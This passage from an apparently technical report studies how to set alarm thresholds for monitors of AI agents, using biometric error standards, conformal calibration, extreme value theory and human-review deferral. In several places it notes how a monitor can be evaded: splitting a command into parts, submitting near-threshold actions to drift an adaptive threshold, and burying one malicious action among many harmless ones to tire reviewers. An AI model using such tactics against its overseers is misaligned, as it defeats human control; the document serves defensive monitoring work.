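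Phones often let people enroll several fingers, and each one gives an impostor another template to match. FIDO calculates the combined false accept rate with the same formula as for false alarms over several independent checks, and limits it to 1 in 10,000. A phone that accepts any of five fingers therefore needs a rate of about 1 in 50,000 for each. A monitor that allows any action similar to one the user has approved may have the same problem, because each approval adds another action that an unsafe one can resemble.

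NIST's continuing evaluations of commercial software also report FNMR at a fixed FMR. In these evaluations, such as *IREX 10* for iris recognition, developers submit software and NIST runs it on data the developers never see. The figures below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of NIST's face recognition results by Neurotechnology, a face recognition vendor. It covers results as of October 19, 2026, when NIST's table listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers.

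| Photos compared | Fixed FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the head turned at least 45 degrees further in one | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
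| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Because the FMR is fixed, poor photos lead to more rejected travelers, not more accepted impostors. Kiosk photos produce the most rejections even though their FMR is set ten times higher than the one for border photos. Algorithms also differ widely. On border photos, one from the company Iris ID placed 112th in March 2026 with an FNMR of 1.08%, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

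The ranking of systems can depend on the operating point. In NIST's *MINEX III Compliant Submissions*, a list of fingerprint software, Bio Web Solutions has the lowest FNMR, 0.018%, when the test uses two fingers and an FMR of 1 in 100, with Innovatrics just behind. With one finger and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, Innovatrics has the lower FNMR of the two, at 0.29% compared with 0.49%. The number of fingers also differs between the tests, so the stricter FMR may not be the only reason the order changes.

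An operator of an agent monitor can't copy these limits, because scores for safe and unsafe actions overlap far more than biometric scores do. For two normal curves of equal width, meeting NIST's limits exactly takes a separation d′ of about 5.4. The best result on visa and border photos implies about 7.7, and the median result on kiosk photos implies about 5.4. These conversions are rough, because the curves may not stay normal so far from the mean. Ray's results for Llama Guard 3 imply a separation of 1.4 on instructions and 2.4 on tool calls. A threshold that missed only 1 in 10,000 unsafe actions would flag 91% of safe ones at a separation of 2.4 and 99% at 1.4.

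### Minimum and actual detection cost

Speaker recognition has a measure that includes costs and rarity. The task in NIST's speaker evaluations, as NIST (2024) defines it, is to decide whether a particular target person is present in a recording. For a monitor, the thing to detect is an unsafe action, so the terms "miss" and "false alarm" carry over directly. The evaluation plan from NIST (2018) gives the detection cost at a threshold θ, which can be written as

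cost(θ) = C_miss · P_target · miss rate(θ) + C_false · (1 − P_target) · false alarm rate(θ)

This is the expected cost from the previous section, with the base rate written as P_target. Evaluation organizers choose the two costs and P_target, and sometimes revise them. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) lists updated cost parameters among that year's changes.

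TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speaker recognition challenge, sets both costs to 1 and P_target to 0.01. With these costs, the detection cost at the equal-error threshold is the EER. A system with an EER of 5% would therefore have a detection cost of 0.05 at that threshold, while rejecting every recording would give a detection cost of only 0.01.

TidyVoice reports the minimum detection cost, which is the lowest cost at any threshold on the test data. Finding that threshold requires the correct test labels, so it can only be chosen in hindsight. The actual detection cost uses a threshold fixed before the test. The difference between the two costs is due to a poorly set threshold.

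Suppose one action in 10,000 is unsafe and a miss costs as much as 1,000 false blocks. The detection cost, in false blocks per action, is then about 0.1 × miss rate + false alarm rate. A monitor has these error rates on test data:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Detection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 12% | 0.132 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 20% | 0.070 |
| 0.7 | 2% | 30% | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 40% | 0.045 |
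| 0.9 | 0.1% | 65% | 0.066 |

The minimum cost is 0.045, at a threshold of 0.8. If the operator had fixed the threshold at 0.6 before the test, the actual cost would have been 0.070, with the extra 0.025 due to the poor choice of threshold.

Now suppose a second monitor has a minimum cost of 0.052 and an actual cost of 0.054. The second monitor is better at the current thresholds, but the first would be better if its threshold were improved. Changing the second monitor's threshold could lower its cost by at most 0.002. A developer who compared only AUROCs or minimum costs would choose the first monitor, and one who compared only actual costs would not know that the first was worth adjusting.

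The gap is harder to interpret when the test contains few unsafe actions. A threshold chosen after seeing the results partly fits chance variation in the sample, so the minimum looks lower than any operator could expect to achieve on new data. With 52 unsafe actions, as in Anthropic's test, one more miss raises the miss rate by almost two percentage points.

### Some people cause far more errors than others

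An average error rate can hide large differences between people. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) tested for such differences with data from NIST's 1998 speaker evaluation. The title names four kinds of speaker. Systems work normally for sheep, who are most of the population, and often fail to recognize goats. Lambs are easy to imitate, and wolves are good at passing for other people.

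Doddington and colleagues used only recordings of women speaking into one type of microphone, to exclude some other causes of error. They looked for goats among 39 speakers with at least five recordings each. If all the speakers were equally easy to recognize, their genuine scores would follow the same distribution. Two statistical tests rejected that hypothesis at the 1% level. Tests on 219 speakers gave similar evidence for lambs and wolves.

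At a threshold that accepted 10% of impostors and rejected 1% of true speakers, the most goat-like quarter of the speakers accounted for 75% of the rejections. That widely quoted figure probably rests on only about five errors, which is 1% of the 535 genuine comparisons in the data. The tests on the scores themselves are better evidence. Doddington and colleagues thought that speakers probably vary continuously instead of forming distinct groups, and that people's phones might cause some of the differences.

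A test's result can depend heavily on which people are tested. Doddington and colleagues cite an analysis of the 1997 evaluation in which the share of impostors accepted, at a fixed rejection rate, varied by a factor of nine across different random selections of speakers.

For a monitor, the equivalent of a goat is a type of legitimate task that keeps raising alarms, such as the quotations and template replies that DonkeyRail flagged in Xiao's test. Someone whose job consists of such replies would find the monitor unusable, even if its average false alarm rate was low. A lamb would be a type of task where unsafe actions easily pass as normal, and a wolf would be an attack method that works across many types of task. An operator can look for goats as Doddington and colleagues did, by comparing the scores of safe actions across types of task, if there are several actions of each type.

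*Evaluating Behavioral Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (Eberz, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2017) found that most papers on systems that keep checking a user's identity reported only average error rates. If a system accepts 10% of impostor attempts on average, each impostor might succeed on one attempt in ten, or one impostor in ten might succeed every time. Limiting attempts helps in the first case but not in the second, because those impostors get in on their first attempt.

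Groups can also have different error rates at the same threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold at an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000, then compares the FMR across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. False non-match rates often differ because of poor photography, such as bad lighting for darker or lighter skin. False match rates differ even with excellent photos, because the algorithm produces different distributions of impostor scores for different groups. This can happen when the training data has too few photos of a group.

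Small differences between groups matter when the FMR limit is strict. If a system exactly meets NIST's limits under the equal-width model, but one group's impostor scores are half a standard deviation higher than everyone else's, that group's FMR is more than six times the limit. Since the limit applies to every group, the operator has to raise the threshold by half a standard deviation, which raises the FNMR from 5% to about 13%.

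NIST requires a single fixed threshold and considers it infeasible to vary it by demographic group. A monitor, however, can usually tell a payment from a file edit, so an operator can set a separate threshold for each type of action if there is enough data on each. Gao's tests mostly lacked enough data to do this.

### How far the analogy goes

Biometric researchers can easily create impostor data because any two people make an impostor pair, so 100 people make 4,950 pairs. If none of these pairs produces a false match, and they are treated as independent, the 80% upper bound on the false match rate (FMR) is about 1 in 3,000, which is FIDO's limit for a face test with 100 people. In one face recognition experiment, NIST made 195 billion comparisons using photos of 696,288 people. At an FMR of 1 in a million, that many impostor comparisons would yield about 195,000 false matches to study.

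Unsafe actions don't multiply this way. Even if Anthropic's classifier had caught all 52 overreaching actions in its test, the same kind of bound on its miss rate would have been about 3%. An operator could make artificial impostors by pairing one user's request with an action from another user's session, but these pairs would probably be much easier to detect than real overreach, where the action is usually related to the request.

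Biometrics has a similar weakness. FIDO and NIST measure false matches with "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger without trying to imitate anyone. FIDO warns that the resulting rate gives no information about a dedicated attack, so FIDO tests fakes separately. At level 2+, a system may accept up to 7% of attempts with a given type of fake, 700 times its limit for zero-effort impostors. NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device, such as a phone or security key, partly because the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation. Likewise, a miss rate measured on agents' honest mistakes gives little information about how often a monitor would miss an attacker who has studied it.

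A biometrics laboratory that recruits its own subjects also knows whether two fingerprints come from the same finger. But whether an agent's action is unsafe can be a matter of opinion. For example, pairs of annotators agreed on only 80% of agents' records. If 1% of the actions labeled unsafe were really safe, a perfect monitor would appear to have a miss rate of 1%. That is a hundred times NIST's limit on false matches, so nobody could use those labels to show that a monitor met such a limit.

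Allowing retries also works less well for agent monitors than for fingerprint login. A second login attempt does little for an impostor because each attempt is so unlikely to succeed. A second attempt at an unsafe action helps an agent far more when the monitor misses 17% of such attempts, as in the earlier example. The agent can also change what it tries, for example by splitting one command into several, whereas an impostor who makes no effort presents the same finger again. Retries may not help legitimate users, because repeating a safe action that the monitor has flagged may trigger the same alarm.

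Fixing one error rate in advance and reporting the other is still good practice for AI agents, but it may make more sense to fix the false alarm rate than the miss rate. Biometric standards limit the rate of accepted impostors, which correspond to misses, and evaluators have enough impostor comparisons to measure that rate precisely. Gao's procedure limits false alarms instead. Agent operators have many safe actions and very few unsafe ones, so they can usually estimate only the false alarm rate well enough to guarantee it.

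## How can a threshold be set when unsafe examples are scarce?

Anomaly detection sets a threshold from examples of normal behavior alone, by putting it where safe actions rarely exceed it.

### Cutting at a quantile of safe scores

The simplest method is to score a calibration set of safe actions, sort the scores, and cut where the tolerated share lies above. Take the ten safe actions scored at the start of the report and a limit of 10% false alarms. The cut goes at 0.60, the second-highest score, because only the action at 0.80 scores above it. (In this section, an alarm requires a score above the cut, since flagging scores that tie with it could exceed the limit.)

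A threshold set at the second-highest of ten safe scores flags one of those ten actions, or 10%, but on average it will flag more than 10% of new safe actions. If a new safe action's score comes from the same source as the ten old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold when it takes one of the top two places, which happens 2/11 of the time, or about 18%.

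Conformal calibration corrects for this. With n safe scores and a false alarm limit of α, it cuts at the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

A new safe score exceeds the k-th lowest with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is never more than α. For the ten safe actions, k is 9.9 rounded up to 10, so the cut moves to 0.80 and the expected false alarm rate falls to 1/11, or 9%. In such a small sample, the correction halves the number of unsafe actions caught, from the six of ten that score above 0.60 to the three that score above 0.80.

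With more data, the correction has little effect on the threshold. Suppose an operator has 199 safe trajectories (complete records of an agent's run), takes the highest score in each, and wants at most 5% of safe trajectories to raise an alarm. Then k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th-lowest of those scores. If no scores tie, nine calibration trajectories score above the threshold, and a new safe trajectory does so with probability 10/200, or exactly 5%.

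*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* gives an equivalent rule that is easier to remember, which is to add one to the number of false alarms on the calibration set and divide by n + 1. Here that is (9 + 1)/200, or 5%. Adding one amounts to assuming that the next safe trajectory will be a false alarm.

The argument about places assumes that the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Someone given all 200 scores in shuffled order could then only guess which one was new. Independent draws from a source that doesn't change meet this assumption. It fails when the old scores come from a company's coding agents and the new one comes from its email agent, or when an attacker has studied the monitor. Conformal calibration assumes nothing else about the scores, so they don't have to follow a normal curve or be accurate as probabilities.

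### How many safe examples are enough?

The 5% false alarm rate in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. With 199 independent trajectories per set, the true rate at the threshold is above 5% for 46% of possible sets, and between about 3% and 8% for 90% of them.

An operator may instead want 95% confidence that the true share of safe trajectories scoring above the threshold is at most 5%. The highest threshold the data allow is the highest score among the m safe calibration trajectories, so the sample must be large enough for that threshold to meet the requirement. Let v be the score that exactly 5% of safe trajectories exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m calibration scores fall below v. If the trajectories are independent, this happens with probability 0.95^m, which is 0.051 for 58 trajectories and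 0.048 for 59. The operator therefore needs at least 59 safe trajectories.

Gao gives the general formula. To keep the false alarm rate at or below α with a chance of failure of at most δ, the sample must satisfy

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| False alarm limit | Safe examples needed for the limit to hold on average | Needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
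| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and with more safe examples the operator can lower the threshold and catch more unsafe actions under the same guarantee. The next table shows the effect for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, assuming two normal curves of equal width with a separation of 2.

| Safe examples | Position of the cut | Average false alarm rate | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
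| 59 | Highest score | 1.7% | 39% |
| 199 | 5th highest | 2.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 59% |
| Unlimited | Exactly at the limit | 5% | 64% |

An operator with only 59 safe examples therefore loses more than a third of the detection the monitor could achieve at a 5% false alarm rate. Safe examples are usually easy to collect, so gathering more of them may be the simplest way to improve a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms.

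This stronger guarantee requires independent examples, and Gao points out that exchangeability alone isn't enough. Ten attempts at one task tend to score alike, so they count as one example. If Gao had set a threshold for the web tasks anyway, at the highest of the 23 independent safe scores, the chance that the actual false alarm rate exceeded 5% would have been as high as 31%.

### Extrapolating to very rare false alarms

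Some operators need a false-alarm limit far below 5%, such as the rate of about 1 in 12,000 at which half of the alarms were real in an earlier example. Conformal calibration would need about 12,000 safe examples to meet that limit on average, and about 36,000 to meet it with 95% confidence.

Extreme value theory can be used to set such a threshold with less data. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) traces the theory's development to a 1953 storm that overwhelmed the dikes of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people there. Scientists then had to find a dike height that waves would almost never exceed. They couldn't find it by counting past waves, because a wave higher than any on record has an observed frequency of zero.

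The theory's central result is that the largest values from very different distributions have tails of only a few shapes. One can therefore fit a curve to the highest observed scores and extend it beyond them. Siffer and colleagues use a version called peaks over threshold:

1. Choose a fairly high score t, such as the one that 2% of safe scores exceed.
2. For each of the N scores above t, record the excess, the amount by which it exceeds t.
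3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. It has a scale σ and a shape γ, and a larger γ means a heavier tail.
4. Calculate the threshold z that safe scores should exceed with the tolerated probability q.

The last step follows from the fitted curve. A safe score exceeds t with probability of about N/n, where n is the number of safe scores. Given that it does, the fitted curve puts the probability that it also exceeds z at (1 + γ(z − t)/σ)^(−1/γ). Setting the product of the two equal to q and solving for z gives

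z = t + (σ/γ) · [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1]

Suppose an operator has n = 10,000 safe scores on a scale with no upper limit, and N = 200 of them exceed t = 4. The fit gives σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, and the operator wants one false alarm in 100,000 safe actions, so q = 0.00001. Then qn/N is 0.0005, and the threshold z is about 9.7. A quantile of the same 10,000 scores could not support a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 10,000.

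The threshold depends heavily on γ, which can be estimated only roughly from 200 excesses (the standard error is about 0.08). With the same σ, a γ of 0 would give a threshold of 7.8, and a γ of 0.2 would give 12.9. If the true γ were 0.2, the threshold of 9.7 would produce about five times as many false alarms as intended. Unlike conformal calibration, this method has no finite-sample guarantee.

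Choosing t also involves a compromise, because a high t leaves too few excesses for a stable fit, while a low t brings in ordinary scores that don't belong to the tail (*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series*, 2021). *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) follows a recommendation from Siffer and colleagues to start the tail at the top 2% of scores and choose q between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) also uses the top 2% and requires at least 30 excesses, which takes about 1,500 scores.

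The method's main attraction is that it can be used for very low rates, but researchers don't always use it for them. The spacecraft paper aims for a tail probability of 1%, for which an ordinary quantile of 1,500 scores would also work. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle reach rates below 1/n, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%. Gao avoids extrapolating the tail altogether.

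Scores from agent monitors may also be poorly suited to the method. A language model that rates risk from 0 to 100 produces many tied scores, and a guard model whose scores cluster at zero and one leaves very little tail to fit. The model's raw log-odds, or a probe's output before the logistic function is applied, would probably work better.

Siffer and colleagues also adapt the method to a continuous stream with an algorithm called SPOT, which sets an initial threshold from about 1,000 values. It flags any later value above the threshold and leaves it out of the model. When a value falls between t and the threshold, SPOT adds it to the excesses and refits the curve. On an agent monitor, an attacker could gradually raise the threshold by submitting actions that score just below it, so an operator might prefer to update only from actions that someone has reviewed.

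### DreamGuard's two thresholds

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal calibration to a monitor for AI agents. Before each action, the monitor predicts the state that would follow and produces two scores. The first estimates whether the action would do harm immediately. The second estimates whether the run so far is building toward harm, as when an agent finds an internal file, copies it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. DreamGuard smooths the second score over recent steps and combines it with the first into a fused score, which rises when any one part of the evidence is strong.

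DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate-harm score reaches the block threshold. Otherwise, it holds the action if the fused score reaches the hold threshold. Holding also interrupts the agent, but it is meant for weaker or accumulated evidence.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from safe runs alone, although they trained the scores on unsafe ones too. For the hold threshold, they take the highest fused score in each safe run, sort these maximums, and apply the conformal rule. They set the block threshold in the same way from the highest immediate-harm scores, with a stricter false alarm limit. Because they use each run's maximum, the limits apply to whole runs, regardless of length or how strongly the scores at successive steps depend on each other. The limit on all interruptions is the sum of the two limits. For example, limits of 5% for holds and 1% for blocks guarantee only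 that at most 6% of safe runs are interrupted on average.

DreamGuard's version of the rule also caps k at n. If the sample is too small for the chosen limit, the threshold falls back to the highest safe score, and the false alarm rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within the limit. With ten safe trajectories and a 5% limit, for example, the expected false alarm rate would be 9%. The standard rule would raise no alarms in that case, which at least makes the shortage of data obvious.

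Lin and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build up over several steps. On separate SafetyDrift trajectories, DreamGuard had a false alarm rate of 3.7% and intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs. The 3.7% looks like one false alarm in 27 safe runs, which would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. On three other benchmarks, which the guarantee doesn't cover, the same thresholds gave false alarm rates from 9.8% to 29.4%.

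In a live test on 100 tasks, α was listed as 0.6. If this is the α in the guarantee, the guarantee allowed alarms on 60% of safe runs, which is little protection against false alarms. The measured results were much better. With DreamGuard, 47 of 52 harmless tasks succeeded, compared with 49 without a guardrail, and the number of unsafe cases handled safely rose from 9 to 35 of 48.

### A limit on false alarms does not limit misses

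A threshold set only from safe scores does not depend on the scores of unsafe actions. Conformal calibration could set a threshold that flags 5% of safe actions even for a monitor that assigned scores at random, but that monitor would catch only 5% of unsafe actions. Any monitor calibrated this way will miss unsafe actions whose scores are typical of safe ones.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* calibrated thresholds in this way for several tasks. False alarms stayed within the limit on average, but detection rates varied widely. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the paper, with a 20% false alarm limit one monitor detected about 99.5% of harmful outputs on FineHarm, a set of conversations labeled for harm. With the same limit, another monitor detected only 32% on a set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. The FineHarm monitor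 had been trained on data of the same kind, while the other was a general safety classifier.

The quality of the score also mattered in a test on mathematics. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, a model trained to check each step of a solution caught more than 90% of wrong solutions. The solving model's own confidence in its words, which requires no separate model, caught about half. An operator who had only correct solutions for calibration couldn't have seen this difference, because both scores met the false alarm limit.

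Misses become more common if the score itself comes only from safe data. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built such detectors from language models' activations and tested them on harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreak attacks. One detector sorts the activations of safe text into clusters and scores a new text by its distance from the nearest cluster's center. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best such detector for each of six models caught 36% to 73% of unsafe examples, while a simple probe trained on unsafe examples caught 88% to 96%.

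A detector built from safe data doesn't require examples of each kind of harm. But it measures unfamiliarity, and harmless text can be unfamiliar too. When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, the clustering detector's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. They then adjusted the scores within each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, and the AUROC rose above 0.96 for all six models. A few unsafe examples can therefore help a lot, at least if they resemble the ones the detector will be used to catch.

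### What zero misses can show

The few unsafe examples an operator has can also serve as a test. Suppose the operator fixes a threshold from safe data, runs n unsafe examples through the monitor, and it misses none. If the true miss rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, that rate is approximately

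p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a threshold misses none of n unsafe examples, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. This is the same calculation that gave 59 safe examples, applied to misses. With no misses in 59 tests, the miss rate could still be up to about 5%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss. One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

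Even if a monitor caught all 35 attacker instructions in Ray's AgentDojo data, that would show only that it misses fewer than about 8% of such instructions. Adding more versions of the same attack doesn't help much. For instance, testing a monitor on Xiao's 72 versions of one copying procedure provides little evidence about whether it would catch a different procedure. The bound also doesn't hold if the operator lowers the threshold after seeing which examples the monitor missed.

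### Calibrating on unsafe examples

An operator can also turn conformal calibration around to limit misses. Ray sorts the scores of n unsafe examples and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest, where

k = (n + 1)δ, rounded down

and δ is the tolerated miss rate. The monitor blocks everything at or above that score. A new unsafe action falls below it with probability of at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. This requires exchangeability only among unsafe actions, so the mix of safe actions can change without affecting the limit on misses.

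If k rounds down to zero, no observed score is low enough, so the rule blocks everything. At a 5% miss target, this happens with fewer than 19 unsafe examples. Ray repeatedly split AgentDojo's instructions in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. Each half contained 17 or 18 of the 35 attacker instructions, so the rule blocked everything for all 23 language models.

All 35 scores would have been enough to set a threshold, but none would have remained for testing. The threshold would also have been the lowest of the 35. For Gemma-2-9B, it would have blocked at least as many of the users' instructions as Ray's threshold for a 10% target, which was the lowest attacker score in each half. As noted earlier, Ray's threshold missed 1% of the attackers' instructions and blocked 78% of the users'.

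The miss rate was so far below 10% partly because, with so few examples, the rule can't place the threshold any higher than the lowest score. Many instructions may also share the lowest ratings, in which case blocking one blocks them all. Relaxing the target to 20% raised Gemma's miss rate to 13.8%, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, so the test was not enough to confirm that the target had been met. Ray tried four targets for each of the 23 models. The rule blocked everything in 24 of the 92 cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate was within the target in only 26. In the other 42, the measured miss rate met the target but the upper bound did not.

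Ray's smaller test on 60 tool calls helps distinguish the effects of having too few examples from those of a weak monitor. The table shows the share of safe calls that the rule blocked at each miss target, averaged over 400 random splits.

| Model size (parameters) | AUROC | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.53 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 0.92 | 100% | 58% | 15% |
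| 7 billion | 0.98 | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 0.998 | 100% | 4% | 0% |

At the 5% target, even the largest model blocked every call, although its scores separated safe from unsafe calls almost perfectly. More unsafe examples would fix this, but they wouldn't help the smallest model, whose scores were little better than chance and which blocked every call at every target. The guarantee was valid in both cases because a monitor that blocks every call misses no unsafe ones, but such a monitor makes the agent unusable.

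The shortage gets worse if the target applies to a whole task. To keep the chance of any miss in a 20-action task below 5%, Ray's first method divides the target by 20, giving 0.25% per action. The rule then needs at least 399 unsafe examples to avoid blocking everything. Ray's alternative calibrates on whole tasks, using the lowest score among the unsafe actions in each one, much as DreamGuard uses the highest score in each safe run. This brings the minimum back down to 19 unsafe tasks, but the tasks then have to be exchangeable as wholes, which is harder to ensure when agents' work varies in length and kind.

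An operator with a few dozen unsafe examples can calculate one threshold that limits false alarms and another that limits misses. If the threshold for misses is higher, any threshold between the two meets both limits. For Gemma, the threshold for misses is far lower, so no single threshold meets both limits, and the operator needs another way to handle actions that score between the two.

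## What can be done with actions that fall in the overlap?

A monitor can use two thresholds instead of one. It allows actions that score below the lower threshold, blocks those at or above the upper one, and defers the rest to a second check or a person.

### When a question is worth its cost

The classic rule for placing the two thresholds comes from pattern recognition, where a machine may decline to classify a doubtful case. C. K. Chow derived it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let C_ask be the cost of asking, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. If an action has probability p of being unsafe, the average costs are

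allow: p · C_miss

block: (1 − p) · C_false

ask: C_ask

Asking is cheaper than allowing when p is above C_ask/C_miss, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − C_ask/C_false. The monitor should therefore ask when

C_ask / C_miss < p < 1 − C_ask / C_false

In the simplest version, both errors carry a penalty of 1. If asking carries a penalty of 0.2, the band for asking runs from 20% to 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. Actions at 88% and 96% get the same decision, so the monitor only has to place each action on the correct side of the 20% and 80% thresholds.

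*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) covers the case where the two kinds of error have unequal costs. Asking is the best choice for a band of scores only if C_ask is less than C_miss · C_false / (C_miss + C_false), where C_ask is the cost of asking, C_miss is the cost of allowing an unsafe action, and C_false is the cost of blocking a safe one. When C_miss is much larger than C_false, this limit is just below C_false, so asking has to cost less than blocking a safe action.

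Suppose that missing an unsafe action is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, and that asking a question is a fifth as bad as one false block. The monitor should then allow actions with less than a 0.02% chance of being unsafe, block those above 80%, and ask about the rest. If it couldn't ask, it would block everything from 0.1% upward. Questions replace most of those blocks and cover some actions that the monitor would otherwise have allowed.

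For a monitor with d′ = 2 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the two edges correspond to scores of 1.35 and 6.30. Hardly any action scores above 6.30, so this monitor almost always either allows an action or sends it to a reviewer. Its expected loss is equivalent to 0.044 false blocks per action, compared with 0.072 for the best single threshold. With d′ = 1, the loss falls from 0.099 to 0.081. These reductions require the reviewer's attention. At d′ = 2, the monitor sends about 8.9% of all actions for review, and only about one in 1,200 of those is unsafe.

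### Reviewers who make mistakes

Nobody who answers 1,200 questions to find one unsafe action will always be right. *CATWAY* (2026), which deals with robots that can ask about an unclear instruction, gives the general rule: the cost of asking is the cost of the question plus the expected cost of the decision made after the answer. Suppose the reviewer approves a share m of the unsafe actions but never rejects a safe one. Asking then costs C_ask + p · m · C_miss, and the band becomes

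C_ask / ((1 − m) · C_miss) < p < (C_false − C_ask) / (C_false + m · C_miss)

With the same costs as before:

| Unsafe actions the reviewer approves | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|
| None | 0.020% and 80% |
| 10% | 0.022% and 0.79% |
| 50% | 0.040% and 0.16% |
| 80% or more | Never |

The upper edge of the review range, above which actions are blocked without review, falls fastest. An action with a 5% chance of being unsafe should be blocked even if the reviewer catches 90% of unsafe actions, because blocking it does less expected harm than risking a wrong approval.

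The same reasoning applies when the second check is a model. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that a system should pass a case to a second classifier only if the second is more likely to be right by a margin that exceeds the cost of running it. Doubt about an action is therefore not enough reason to defer it. Deferral doesn't improve the decision if the reviewer lacks the same fact as the monitor.

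Reviewers may also become less reliable as a monitor sends them more actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 actions it received, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. The safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. With a capacity of 50 actions instead of 25, the best policy sent 72%.

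An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when a policy required approval for 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When a policy required approval for 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions to reach that rate. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, so the simulation shows how a limit on attention would work but not where that limit is.

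### Setting the two edges in practice

The lower edge in the example is a probability of 0.02%, and few monitors are accurate at probabilities that small. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public guard models on kinds of input they had not been trained on, such as agents' records and custom policies. Every model's confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on at least one kind of input. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class.

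An operator can set both edges from error rates on a calibration set, without using probabilities. The lower edge is the threshold that limits misses, and the upper edge is the one that limits false alarms. This method does not make up for a weak monitor. With Ray's threshold for limiting Gemma-2-9B's misses, for example, the system would question or block most of the users' own instructions.

Another approach is to train a model to choose directly between executing an action, asking about it and refusing it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) did this in *SAFETY SENTRY* by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on records of agents working with real business software. The model refuses if "refuse" is its most likely answer. If not, it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask", executes if the result reaches a threshold, and asks otherwise. With a threshold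 of 0.68, the model chose "ask" for 5.1% of the actions it should have executed and "execute" for 5.0% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted to do the same task, had error rates of 13.5% and 14.8%.

Part of that gap probably exists because Safety Sentry was trained on the labeling scheme, while the other models had seen it only in a prompt. On an email service left out of training, Safety Sentry's rate of needless questions rose to 16.5%. The threshold that best balanced the two errors also ranged across services, from 0.38 for a ticketing system to 0.78 for a password manager.

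Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) keeps the thresholds outside the model. A small model estimates probabilities for the answers to five fixed questions about each action, such as whether it is within the scope of the task. Ordinary code then compares these probabilities with thresholds to decide whether to allow the action, block it or ask a person.

Leaving the decision to the agent is riskier, because language models have very different built-in thresholds for asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models predictions to make, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple rule was in each case. GPT-5-mini tended to act once that accuracy was above about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. Model size did not predict the threshold.

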